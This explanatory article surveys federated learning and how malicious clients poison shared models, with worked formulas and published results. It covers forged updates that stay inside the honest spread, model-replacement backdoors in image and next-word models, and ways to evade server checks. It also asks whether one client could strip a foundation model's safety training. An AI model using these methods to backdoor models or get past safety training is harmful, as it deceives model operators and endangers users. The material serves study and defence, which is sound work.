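# Attacks and defences in federated learning, and what carries over to foundation models

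## What is federated learning, and who can attack it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without moving the data. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters. A central server combines these changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm. This work at Google was motivated by phones, which hold messages and photos that make good training data but that people have reasons to keep private. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType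 keyboard, and lists proposed uses in reinsurance, drug discovery and hospital records.

Because federated learning leaves the data with the clients, the server cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. Keeping the data there also protects privacy only partly, since an update computed from private data carries information about that data. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that if the model's inputs are simple word counts, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed. A large literature, covered by surveys since 2019, studies both problems, mostly using small models trained from scratch. In newer work, clients jointly adapt a large pretrained model instead, and it is not obvious how much of the older knowledge holds there.

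### One round of FedAvg

A round starts when the server picks some clients. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current parameters w, and each client k trains on its own data until it has its own version, wₖ. It sends back wₖ, or the difference wₖ − w, which comes to the same thing. The server then takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of training examples, nₖ:

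w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here n is the total number of examples held by the clients in the round. This rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 1.0, and three clients A, B and C have 100, 300 and 600 examples. After local training, their values are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9. The server computes the weighted average 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.10. Client A's value changed the most, but C has six times as much data and its value moved the other way, so the shared parameter rises by only 0.1.

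Now suppose A is dishonest and wants the new value to be 5.0. B and C together contribute 0.90. If A can guess that figure, it sends 41, because 0.1 × 41 + 0.90 = 5.0. Nothing in the formula prevents this. More generally, Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* that a single compromised participant can move a plain average anywhere.

How much work a client does before it reports is a design choice. At the minimum it computes one gradient, meaning the slope of its average error with respect to each parameter, over all its data at the current w. The server averages the gradients gₖ and takes one step against them, with a step size η (the learning rate):

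w_new = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

McMahan and colleagues call this FedSGD. With η = 0.1 and gradients of −10, −2 and +1, the three clients above again produce 1.10, because averaging the gradients and then taking one step gives the same result as having each client take one step and then averaging the models.

In FedAvg, a client with nₖ examples splits them into batches of size B and passes over them E times, so it takes E · nₖ / B steps before it sends anything to the server. With 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes, that is 300 steps. From the second step on, each client computes gradients at weights that only it has reached, so FedAvg is no longer equivalent to FedSGD. The server receives the sum of the client's steps but not the intermediate weights. Reconstructing the client's data is therefore a different problem than under FedSGD, where the server receives a single gradient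 computed at known weights.

FedAvg has clients do extra local work to save bandwidth. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones upload at 1 MB per second or less, so they compared methods by the number of communication rounds needed. With MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, spread evenly over 100 clients, a small convolutional network reached 99 per cent accuracy after 626 rounds of FedSGD, compared with 20 rounds of FedAvg with 300 local steps per round.

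It is a little surprising that this works, because averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a useless model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random values, the result performed badly, but when both had started from the same values, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either original model. FedAvg relies on a shared starting point, and restarts every client from the same w each round.

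### Phones, institutions and uneven data

Federated learning covers two quite different settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices, and there can be up to ten billion of them. Typically, according to Avent and colleagues, the server selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round, training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, and at least 5 per cent of the selected devices drop out of any given round. The cross-silo setting has roughly 2 to 100 clients, usually hospitals, banks or other organisations, which are almost always online and can take part in every round.

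A single dishonest participant has far less influence in a federation of phones than in a federation of hospitals. If the server draws 1,000 phones per round from a population of ten million, each phone takes part on average once in 10,000 rounds, and then with about a thousandth of the weight. A dishonest hospital in a federation of ten takes part every round with about a tenth of the weight, and it can adjust its attack as it watches the model change. Lyu and colleagues mark every class of attack in their summary as relevant to federations of businesses and none as relevant to federations of consumer devices. That division is probably too sharp, because an attacker who controls a large pool of phones, or registers fake ones, can also take part repeatedly.

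In both settings, the clients' data differ. If the server could assign all the examples to clients at random, a model's average error on each client's data would, in expectation, equal its average error on everyone's data. Researchers call such data IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients' data are non-IID, and in the worst case, how well a model does on one client's data is no guide to how well it does on everyone's.

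Avent and colleagues list several ways clients' data can differ. The inputs can differ, as when people write the same word in different handwriting. The mix of labels can differ from place to place, since kangaroos, for example, are found in Australia and in zoos. The same label can cover things that look different, such as parked cars in winter with and without snow. People can also label the same thing differently, as when they judge the sentiment of a sentence. Finally, some clients have far more data than others. Most experiments imitate only the uneven mix of labels, but Avent and colleagues expect real datasets to combine all of these differences.

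The standard way to simulate uneven client data comes from McMahan and colleagues, who sorted the MNIST digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients saw only two digits. On that split the same network needed 229 rounds of FedAvg, compared with 20 on an even split, but still fewer than the 483 that FedSGD needed. With five local steps, each over a client's full data, FedAvg needed 1,000 rounds, more than FedSGD. Training was faster on the uneven data for a next-character model trained on Shakespeare, with each speaking role as a client. FedAvg needed 41 rounds on the natural split and 192 on a shuffled one. McMahan and colleagues suspect that a few roles with many lines made local training unusually productive.

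Non-IID data make attacks harder to detect because honest clients with unusual data also send unusual updates. A server that treats every outlier as an attack will therefore discard updates from some of the clients it most needs to learn from.

### Who attacks, and with what access

The literature classifies attackers mainly by their position in the system. The table below follows the actor-by-actor account in Avent and colleagues, with details from Lyu and colleagues and from *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Secure aggregation, which appears in the table, is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates.

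| Attacker | What it sees | What it can change | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client | Its own data, and the shared model in each round it joins | Its training data, its local training procedure, and the update it sends | General damage, or a targeted behaviour; sometimes other clients' private data |
| Honest-but-curious server | Every version of the shared model and, without secure aggregation, each client's update | Nothing; it follows the protocol | Private data |
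| Malicious server | The same as the honest-but-curious server, plus whatever it can provoke clients into revealing | The model it sends out and the way it combines updates | Mainly private data; it could also damage the model or plant a behaviour directly |
| Outsider with the final model | The model's answers to queries, or all its parameters if the model runs on a device the outsider controls | Nothing during training; only the inputs it feeds the finished model | Private data from the training set, wrong answers to crafted inputs, or a copy of the model |

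Poisoning is a client's attempt to corrupt the shared model. The client can tamper with its training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then train as instructed, or it can skip training and write the update itself. Writing the update directly is at least as powerful, because the client can write any update that bad data could produce. The extreme case is a Byzantine client, which may send any numbers at all, whether through malice or a fault.

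An attacker can lower the model's accuracy overall or plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an image classifier labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right. A backdoor is hard to notice because it hardly changes overall accuracy.

A client can also be curious about other clients' data. It never sees their updates, but it can compare the shared model from one round to the next, and the difference reflects what everyone else contributed. Surveys disagree on how much a client can learn this way. Lyu and colleagues say clients can infer general properties of other clients' data, or tell whether a given record was in that data, but that only a server can recover actual training examples. Raj P V and colleagues, writing six years later, say clients can recover them too.

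Avent and colleagues observe that an attacker who compromises the server can easily do general or targeted damage. They set this case aside because the remedy, proof that the server computed honestly, looks the same in any distributed system. The summary tables in the surveys by Lyu and by Raj P V also list only participants as sources of poisoning. In most of what follows, the server therefore either defends against malicious clients or spies on honest ones. These roles conflict because a defending server needs to inspect each client's update, while secure aggregation hides individual updates to prevent spying.

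### Foundation models in a federation

A foundation model is a large model trained by its developer on broad data, which others then adapt to many tasks. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Advances and Open Challenges in Federated Foundation Models* that Meta's first LLaMA model took three weeks to train on 2,048 high-end graphics processors, which puts training from scratch out of reach for most organisations that hold interesting data. These organisations can instead adapt an existing model, and federated learning lets them do it together, producing a federated foundation model. In *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2024) give law, healthcare and finance as examples of fields where the useful text is proprietary or private.

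Size is the first obstacle. The largest model that McMahan and colleagues trained had 4,950,544 parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and takes up about 350 GB. At McMahan's upload speed of 1 MB per second, one client would need about four days to upload a single GPT-3 update.

The most direct approach is full fine-tuning, in which every client trains all the parameters and the server averages them. At this scale, it needs a way to reduce the traffic. Li and colleagues describe a method that doesn't use ordinary gradients. A client shifts all the parameters slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and uses the difference between the two errors to decide how far to move along that direction. The direction is generated from a random seed, so the client needs to send only seeds and single numbers, a few thousand bytes in all, and the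 receiver can regenerate the rest. But methods of this type generally need many more iterations.

Far more of the work that Li and colleagues survey freezes the pretrained model and trains only a small add-on. The server averages the clients' add-ons with FedAvg, as it would whole models. The add-on can be a small network inserted between layers, trainable vectors placed in front of the input, or the low-rank matrices described below. In their comparison, these methods transmit 0.1 to 30 per cent as much as full fine-tuning. The range is wide partly because the studies differ in set-up. The models are small by present standards, with 66 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

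A less common approach uses the foundation model to write training data. In PPC-GPT, one of the systems in Li and colleagues' survey, clients send the server prompts with enough random noise added to mask individual details. A large model on the server turns these prompts into synthetic examples with worked reasoning, which the server uses to train a smaller model. The clients then retrain the smaller model on their real data. Because clients send prompts instead of model updates, the privacy question is what the text of those prompts reveals.

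The dominant add-on is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) describes it as a standard way to adapt large models, with or without a federation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task changes its weights in only a few independent directions. They leave a pretrained weight matrix W as it is and add a product of two thin matrices:

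W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one. Only A and B change during training.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, W has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value projections in each attention layer of GPT-3, using rank 4, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to about 35 MB. A client could upload that in about 35 seconds at McMahan's rate.

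Averaging LoRA adapters can introduce an error that averaging whole models does not. The change to the model is the product BA, but the simplest federated version averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, and the product of two averages is not generally the average of the products. Suppose A and B are single numbers, and one client holds B = 1 and A = 1 while another holds B = −1 and A = −1. Each client's product would add 1 to the weight, but the averages of A and B are both 0, so the server adds nothing. Clients that start each round from the same A and B will rarely end up this far apart, but some error remains whenever their matrices diverge.

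Several variants deal with this and related problems. *RW-LoRA* (2026) lists methods that stack the clients' adapters, share only one of the two matrices, or add a correction that makes the average exact, and notes that most of them still depend on a central server. Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026), in *FedLoVA*, found that the value projection settles much faster than the query projection. In their method, clients train both adapters but send only the value one, which cuts communication by up to 7.8 times compared with other federated methods, at similar or better accuracy. The attackers in the table above therefore hold the same positions in these systems, but what they can see and change depends on which parts of the adapter are shared.

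Several things about this setting could make results from the small-model literature fail:

- Training starts from a capable model rather than from random values. Does that leave an attacker less room, because there is less left to learn, or does a planted behaviour last longer because later rounds change so little? And what happens if the pretrained model was already compromised when the clients received it?
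- Clients train and send a small fraction of the parameters. Are 65,536 numbers enough to carry a backdoor that once had millions to hide in? Can a server still tell bad updates from good ones, and can it still recover private text from so small an update?
- The output is generated text. A digit classifier is right or wrong, and older experiments measure attacks by counting errors. What counts as a successful attack on a model that writes paragraphs, and how would a server notice one?
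- Developers train many foundation models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. Can one client in a federation remove that safety training for everybody, and would any defence designed for image classifiers register the change?

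## How can malicious clients spoil the model or plant hidden behaviour in it?

In the earlier example with three clients, A set the shared parameter to 5.0 by guessing what B and C would contribute and sending 41 to make up the difference. The trick works on a model of any size, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). Suppose the server adds up the updates V₁ to Vₙ of n clients with fixed, non-zero weights λ₁ to λₙ. (From here on, n counts clients, not examples.) If the last client wants the result to equal some vector U, it sends

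Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The client has subtracted everyone else's contribution in advance, so the sum is exactly U. Giving the client a small weight does not prevent this, because the client can send larger numbers to compensate.

The proof assumes the attacker knows all the other updates, which a real client rarely does. Without them, the attacker cannot reach U exactly, but it can still send an update so large that the others hardly matter, which is enough if it only wants the model to fail.

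### Flipped labels and forged updates

A client can also attack without touching the training software. In label flipping, it swaps labels in its own dataset, for example marking every 7 as a 1. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still uses label flipping as its test case for data poisoning, with the wrong labels picked at random. *FedGraM* (2025) describes a more deliberate version, in which malicious clients first train their own model and then assign each example the label that model gives the lowest probability.

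Label flipping is a weak attack, because a client that trains normally on mislabelled data tends to produce an update of normal size, and averaging dilutes it. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) found that label flipping had limited success against servers that filter out unusual updates.

A client that writes its own update has more freedom. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) lists some crude options: random numbers, an honest update with noise added, or an honest update with its sign reversed. A reversed update does little unless the client scales it up. If nine of ten equally weighted clients send g and the tenth sends −g, the average is 0.8g, and training continues a little more slowly. To push the model backwards, the tenth client must send a reversed update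 more than nine times as long as the honest ones.

An update that large is easy to spot. By 2018 researchers had proposed several rules for combining updates, known as robust aggregation, that limit the effect of outliers. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the extreme values before averaging, and Krum uses only the update closest to its neighbours. These rules all assume that a harmful update looks different from an honest client's.

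### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that hides false values within the normal variation among honest clients. For each parameter, the honest clients' values scatter around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The malicious clients all report μ + zσ, using the largest z that still lets them control the median.

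The worked example by Baruch and colleagues has 50 clients, 24 of them malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients whose values lie further out than their own. Two in 50 is 4 per cent, and in a normal distribution 4 per cent of values lie more than 1.75σ above the mean, so the attackers set z to 1.75. The 24 attackers and the two honest outliers then make up 26 values at or above μ + 1.75σ, which puts the median there. This calculation slightly overstates z, because the two outliers have to come from the 26 honest clients, not from all 50. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark study of poisoning, restates the formula to count only the honest clients, which gives a z of about 1.4. In their experiments, Baruch and colleagues used at most 1.5, to leave a margin for error.

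The attackers estimate μ and σ from the updates their own clients would have sent if they were honest. They do not need to see anyone else's update or know which rule the server uses. The estimate works if their data resemble everyone else's, which the experiments ensured by dividing shuffled data among the machines of an ordinary distributed training job. In a real federation with non-IID data, the estimate would be worse, but honest updates would also vary more, which would let the attackers deviate further.

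The test model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was a convolutional network with about a million parameters that reached 59.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. With a fifth of the 51 clients malicious and z set to 1, accuracy fell by 45 per cent of its original value under the trimmed mean and by 66 per cent, to roughly 20 per cent, under Krum. It fell least under plain averaging, by 28 per cent, because averaging dilutes small shifts that the other rules can treat as the consensus. A server still cannot safely go back to plain averaging because, as Baruch and colleagues point out, the attackers can have one client send a huge update in case the server averages, while the rest stay inside the spread.

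Fang and colleagues treated forging an update as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attacker works out which way the shared model would move without an attack, then looks for the update that pushes it furthest in the opposite direction after the server applies its combining rule. According to *SoK*, the attacker does this against Krum by searching for the largest backward step at which Krum still selects the forged model. If the search fails, the attacker submits more forged models to give the first one close neighbours. On MNIST, this attack raised the error rate of a neural network trained with Krum from 0.11 to 0.75.

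In the full-knowledge version of this attack, the attacker has every client's data and local model. Fang and colleagues regard that as unrealistic in a federation and use it to estimate the worst case. In the partial-knowledge version, the attacker has only the data and local models of the clients it controls. The attack works best when the attacker also knows the server's rule. Otherwise, it guesses a rule, and updates forged against one rule often worked against others too.

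In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, that do not depend on the server's aggregation rule. Both create a forged update by starting from the average of the honest updates and moving a distance γ in a harmful direction, with γ as large as a limit allows. In Min-Max, the forged update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the highest such sum for any honest update.

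Suppose five honest clients send updates of 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 for a single parameter. The mean is 1.0 and the largest gap between any two updates is 0.8. An attacker who wants a lower value can go down to 0.6 and still be within 0.8 of every honest update. Min-Sum gives the same limit here, though not in general. Two attackers who both send 0.6 lower the mean from 1.0 to about 0.89. In a model with many parameters, honest updates differ from the mean in many directions and largely cancel out, while the attackers' updates all differ from it in the same direction.

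As defined, both attacks require the honest clients' updates, but experimenters often substitute the updates that the attackers' own clients would have sent if they were honest. Later papers also define Min-Sum inconsistently. For instance, *FedGraM* caps the sum of distances at the largest single distance between two honest updates, which is far tighter than the original limit, so results reported under the same name may not be comparable.

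Studies disagree about whether staying inside the spread does enough harm. In the example above, the average still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. *FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective in practical federated learning even when the server had no defence, because the permitted deviation was too small to cancel the honest clients' progress. But *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) measured a loss of 17.7 percentage points from Min-Max on MNIST under plain averaging. The amount of local training may explain part of the difference. *FedReview* notes that earlier tests mostly used gradients or updates from a few local steps, and *XFED* describes clients that take a single gradient step per round.

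### Fake clients, and attackers who never communicate

All these attacks assume that the attacker controls a sizeable share of the clients. Fang and colleagues allow up to half. They note that the attacker can compromise real devices or register fake ones (a Sybil attack). Fake clients need little hardware, because one computer can emulate many phones, but they have to pass any checks the server makes on new participants.

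Mouri and colleagues tested two attacks designed for fake clients, MPAF and PoisonedFL, on an MNIST model with an accuracy of about 95 per cent. When 20 per cent of the clients were fake and the server used plain averaging, MPAF lowered accuracy by 84.9 points and PoisonedFL by 83.6. Under FLAME, a defence that clusters the updates and discards outliers, each attack reduced it by less than 4 points.

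Coordinating malicious clients is also difficult. In *A Little Is Enough*, the attackers pool their statistics and send identical updates. If the clients are phones, this means keeping the compromised devices in constant contact. Mouri and colleagues argue that this takes substantial resources and is easy to detect, so they designed XFED, in which the malicious clients exchange nothing. They describe it as the first such attack on the shared model's overall accuracy under robust aggregation. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) had already covered backdoor attackers who do not work together.

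An XFED client works out what it would honestly have sent, φ, and adds a vector of length μ that points in the opposite direction:

φ_malicious = φ − μ · φ / ‖φ‖

Choosing μ is difficult because the client cannot see how widely the honest updates are spread. Mouri and colleagues reason that, once training has settled, honest clients differ from one another by about as much as the shared model changes from round to round, and every client can observe that change. For each parameter, the malicious client takes the median of the changes recorded so far and adds λ times their median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a change from that median. The results for all parameters form a vector, and its length is μ.

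Suppose a one-parameter model has changed by 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.50 and 0.11 in successive rounds. The median change is 0.11. The distances from it are 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.39 and 0, and their median is 0.01. With λ = 4, the value that Mouri and colleagues use, μ is 0.11 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.15. The erratic change of 0.50 hardly affects the estimate.

With 20 per cent of clients malicious, XFED lowered the MNIST model's accuracy by 81.4 points under plain averaging and 79.2 under FLAME. Mouri and colleagues say that it outperforms the other attacks they tested. Their figures show it doing so by a wide margin against FLAME and several other defences, but under the median rule it lowered accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 14.3 for Fang's attack and 12.5 for Min-Sum. XFED also lowered accuracy by only 7.4 points against FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares each update with one computed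 on its own small clean dataset. Most of the experiments used IID data, which makes it easier for a client to guess what the others are sending.

The XFED attackers share only a common program. Mouri and colleagues imagine malware that spreads through infected apps, waits until the phone joins a training round, and then alters the update before the phone sends it. Because every infected phone follows the same procedure, the forged updates work towards the same end without any messages between phones.

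### Planting a backdoor by model replacement

A backdoor attacker wants the shared model to work well. If accuracy falls, the operator may investigate or discard the model, and nobody will use it on the inputs the attacker cares about. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) made this threat well known through its experiments, including one that made a model classify green cars as birds.

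A backdoor's trigger can be a pixel pattern or a semantic feature. With a pixel pattern, the attacker has to add a small mark to an image before the model misclassifies it. A semantic trigger is a feature that unaltered inputs can have, such as a car's colour or the opening words of a sentence, so users who know nothing about the attack can activate the backdoor with their own inputs.

If a malicious client trains on a mixture of normal and backdoored examples and submits the result, averaging with the honest updates removes most of the backdoor's effect, and the rest soon disappears. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore had the attacker scale up its update before sending it, a method they called model replacement.

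The derivation takes a few lines. With n equally weighted clients in a round, the server computes

G_new = G + (1/n) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

where G is the current shared model and Lᵢ is client i's trained version. The attacker has trained a backdoored model X, starting from G, and wants G_new to equal X. Putting X on the left and solving for the attacker's own submission gives

L_attacker = G + n · (X − G) − Σ_others (Lᵢ − G)

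Late in training, the honest clients' changes mostly reflect quirks of their own data and roughly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them. It sends G + n(X − G), multiplying its own change, X − G, by n.

Suppose there are n = 10 clients, a parameter stands at 2.0, and the attacker wants to move it to 2.3. If the other nine clients' changes cancel out, sending a change of 0.3 moves the parameter only to 2.03, while sending 3.0 moves it to 2.3. Early in training, the other changes do not cancel out. If each honest client sends +0.2, together they add 0.18, and the parameter ends up at 2.48 instead of 2.3. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that the honest changes did not cancel out in its experiments either, so it uses a scaling factor between 1 and the number of clients, with higher values when the clients' data are more alike.

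The factor also depends on how far the server moves the model each round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had only 10 clients per round on CIFAR-10 but used a factor of 100, because the server moved the shared model just a tenth of the way towards the clients' average. An attacker who does not know the right factor can raise it each round and check whether the backdoor has appeared. Smaller factors also worked fairly well, and larger ones did not break the model.

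The image experiments used a ResNet18 network with 2.7 million parameters and 100 clients with non-IID data. The attacker tried three triggers: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall. One malicious client, taking part in one round, made the model label almost 100 per cent of trigger images as birds without affecting its ordinary accuracy. The test was narrow, however, because it used 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of only three held-out photographs for each trigger, and no honest client had images with the trigger feature.

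The text experiments used a next-word predictor with 10 million parameters and about 83,000 Reddit users as clients, 100 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete phrases such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a word of its choice. A single malicious client in a single round was again enough. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also let the attacker take part whenever the server selected one of its clients. Controlling 0.01 per cent of clients, or 8 in 80,000, then gave an average success rate of 50 per cent over 100 rounds. Plain data poisoning needed far more clients for the same result, though the paper gives two figures: 400 in the introduction, and 2.5 per cent, which would be 2,000, in the results section. In the image experiments, model replacement with 1 per cent of clients did as well as data poisoning with 20 per cent.

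A scaled update is large, so a server that inspects individual updates might reject it. To evade that check, Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a second term to the attacker's training objective that penalises whatever the server's detector measures, such as the distance from the shared model. If the detector measures only size, the attacker can train without this term and then scale its update to just under the limit.

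Baruch and colleagues showed that attackers can also plant a backdoor without greatly scaling up their updates, by keeping them within the spread of honest ones. With 12 of 51 clients malicious, they trained the backdoor while keeping every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. A bright square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image then made the model output the attacker's label 81 per cent of the time under the trimmed mean and 95 per cent under Krum, compared with 7 per cent under plain averaging. A server that chooses a rule to stop one of these attacks may therefore be more exposed to the other.

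### Split triggers, rare inputs and fading

After the attacker leaves, the backdoor gradually fades as honest clients continue training, even if nobody detects it. The honest clients' updates change the parameters that carry the backdoor and contain nothing that would restore it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes the same fading when a lone attacker spreads its poisoned updates over many rounds.

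How fast a backdoor fades depends on how much it overlaps with honest data. In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the striped-wall trigger worked better than green cars, probably because green cars are closer to what honest clients already have. Backdoors planted very early also faded fast, since the model was still learning patterns common to everyone and its parameters were changing a lot. In the word predictor, 94 per cent of the parameters were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. A client changes only the embeddings of words that appear in its own text, so a backdoor tied to rare words could survive for a long time.

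*Attack of the Tails* (Wang et al., 2020) built on this. Its attackers use real but unusual inputs, from the tail of the data distribution, as triggers. Honest clients are unlikely to hold such inputs, so their training rarely includes the correctly labelled examples that would undo the backdoor. The attackers also keep their updates close to honest ones while they train.

In Neurotoxin, an attack that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, a malicious client confines its poisoned update to parameters that honest updates barely change. Later honest updates are then less likely to overwrite it.

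In 2020, Xie and colleagues published the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger among several malicious clients. If the trigger is a pattern of four small bars, each of four clients trains with a different bar, so no single client's data or update contains the whole pattern. The attacker later shows the model all four bars together. Xie and colleagues reported that the split trigger was stealthier and lasted longer than one shared by all the malicious clients. *CRFL* (2021) tests a defence against a version of DBA in which the malicious clients each scale up their updates and all attack in the same round.

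### The same attacks under one protocol

These results are hard to compare because each group chose its own conditions. Some let the attacker take part once, some at fixed intervals and some in every round, and they split the data among clients differently. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) re-ran the main attacks under a common protocol in *BackFed* and found errors in earlier code. The published implementation of A3FL, an attack described below, allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. Neurotoxin's evaluation had used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it.

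In BackFed's main experiments, the attacker controls 10 per cent of the clients, each with its own data, and the server selects clients at random. The attack starts once the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, during which each malicious client poisons 20 of every 64 training examples. Training then continues for 300 rounds without an attack. The table gives results under plain averaging for CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, and for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, each treated as a client. "Success" is the attack's average success rate over its last 30 rounds. "Survival" is the number of rounds after the attack in which success stayed above 50 per cent.

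| Attack | CIFAR-10 success (%) | CIFAR-10 survival (rounds) | FEMNIST success (%) | FEMNIST survival (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, shared by all attackers | 58.2 | 263 | 65.2 | 48 |
| Pattern split among attackers (DBA) | 37.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Rare inputs (*Attack of the Tails*) | 46.6 | 0 | 91.6 | 198 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9 | 299 | 60.1 | 40 |
| Optimised pattern (IBA) | 100.0 | 299 | 97.6 | 299 |

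DBA did worse than an ordinary shared pattern with the same number of pixels, the opposite of what Xie and colleagues had reported. Dao and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. In the original experiments, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, so the fragments of the trigger always arrived together. When the server picks clients at random, the fragments arrive separately. When Dao and colleagues synchronised the attackers, DBA became more successful and lasted longer.

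They also conclude that backdoors on rare inputs generally last longer than fixed patterns. The FEMNIST results support this, but the CIFAR-10 results do not. The zero on CIFAR-10 means little, though, because the attack never got above 50.5 per cent. Neurotoxin's benefit depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data. With different data, they selected different parameters as the ones honest clients leave unchanged, so their combined updates covered more of the model, including parts that honest updates do change.

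In A3FL and IBA, the attackers repeatedly adjust the trigger against the current shared model until it pushes inputs towards the chosen label. On CIFAR-10, these were the two most successful attacks. On FEMNIST, IBA still came first, but A3FL did slightly worse than a plain fixed pattern. Dao and colleagues attribute the weaker FEMNIST results to the small greyscale images, which leave less room to optimise a trigger. IBA is partly an attack on the finished model rather than a backdoor, because on CIFAR-10 its trigger already fooled the model up to 60 per cent of the time before any malicious client had poisoned anything.

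Model replacement remained effective. When all the malicious clients sent scaled updates in a single round, a backdoor triggered by a fixed pattern succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6 per cent on FEMNIST. The size of the server's steps also affected how long a backdoor lasted. The further the server moved the model each round, the faster the backdoor took hold and the sooner it faded.

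### General damage shows in accuracy, and a backdoor does not

An operator with a test set would notice an error rate of 0.75 when expecting 0.11, and could then remove groups of clients to see whether the model recovers. Baruch and colleagues consider general damage the less interesting goal because the operator learns of the attack and the attacker gains nothing lasting. Smaller losses are harder to recognise, because an operator training a model for a new task does not know how accurate it should be. Against some of the defences that Mouri and colleagues tested, the attacks lowered accuracy by only 5 to 15 points, which an operator could mistake for the effect of difficult data.

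A model's ordinary accuracy gives almost no warning of a backdoor. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten backdoor sentences in the Reddit model at once, each worked at least 90 per cent of the time immediately afterwards. The model's accuracy on its main task fell by less than 1 per cent, which was smaller than its normal variation between rounds. To measure a backdoor's success directly, a tester needs inputs that contain the trigger, and normally only the attacker knows the trigger.

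## How does a server limit bad updates, and when does that fail?

A server that cannot find a backdoor by testing the finished model can still examine the updates before combining them. Robust aggregation rules usually weight every client equally, rather than by dataset size as FedAvg does, because a dishonest client could lie about that size. The rules use different criteria to identify suspicious updates, so the features of honest updates that an attacker has to imitate depend on the rule.

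### Distance from the other updates

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed alongside their proof about averages, picks one client's update and discards the rest. An obvious choice would be the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat that criterion. One sends a huge update that drags the average far from the honest clients. The other sends that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance. Krum therefore counts only near neighbours. With n clients, up to f of them Byzantine, the update Vᵢ gets the score

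s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ

and the server applies the update with the lowest score.

Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10 for one parameter, and the last client is malicious. The plain mean is 2.8. With f = 1, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and each 1.0 scores 0² + 0.1² = 0.01. The update of 10 scores 8.9² + 9² = 160.21. Krum picks one of the two updates with the lowest score, both of which equal the honest mean of 1.0.

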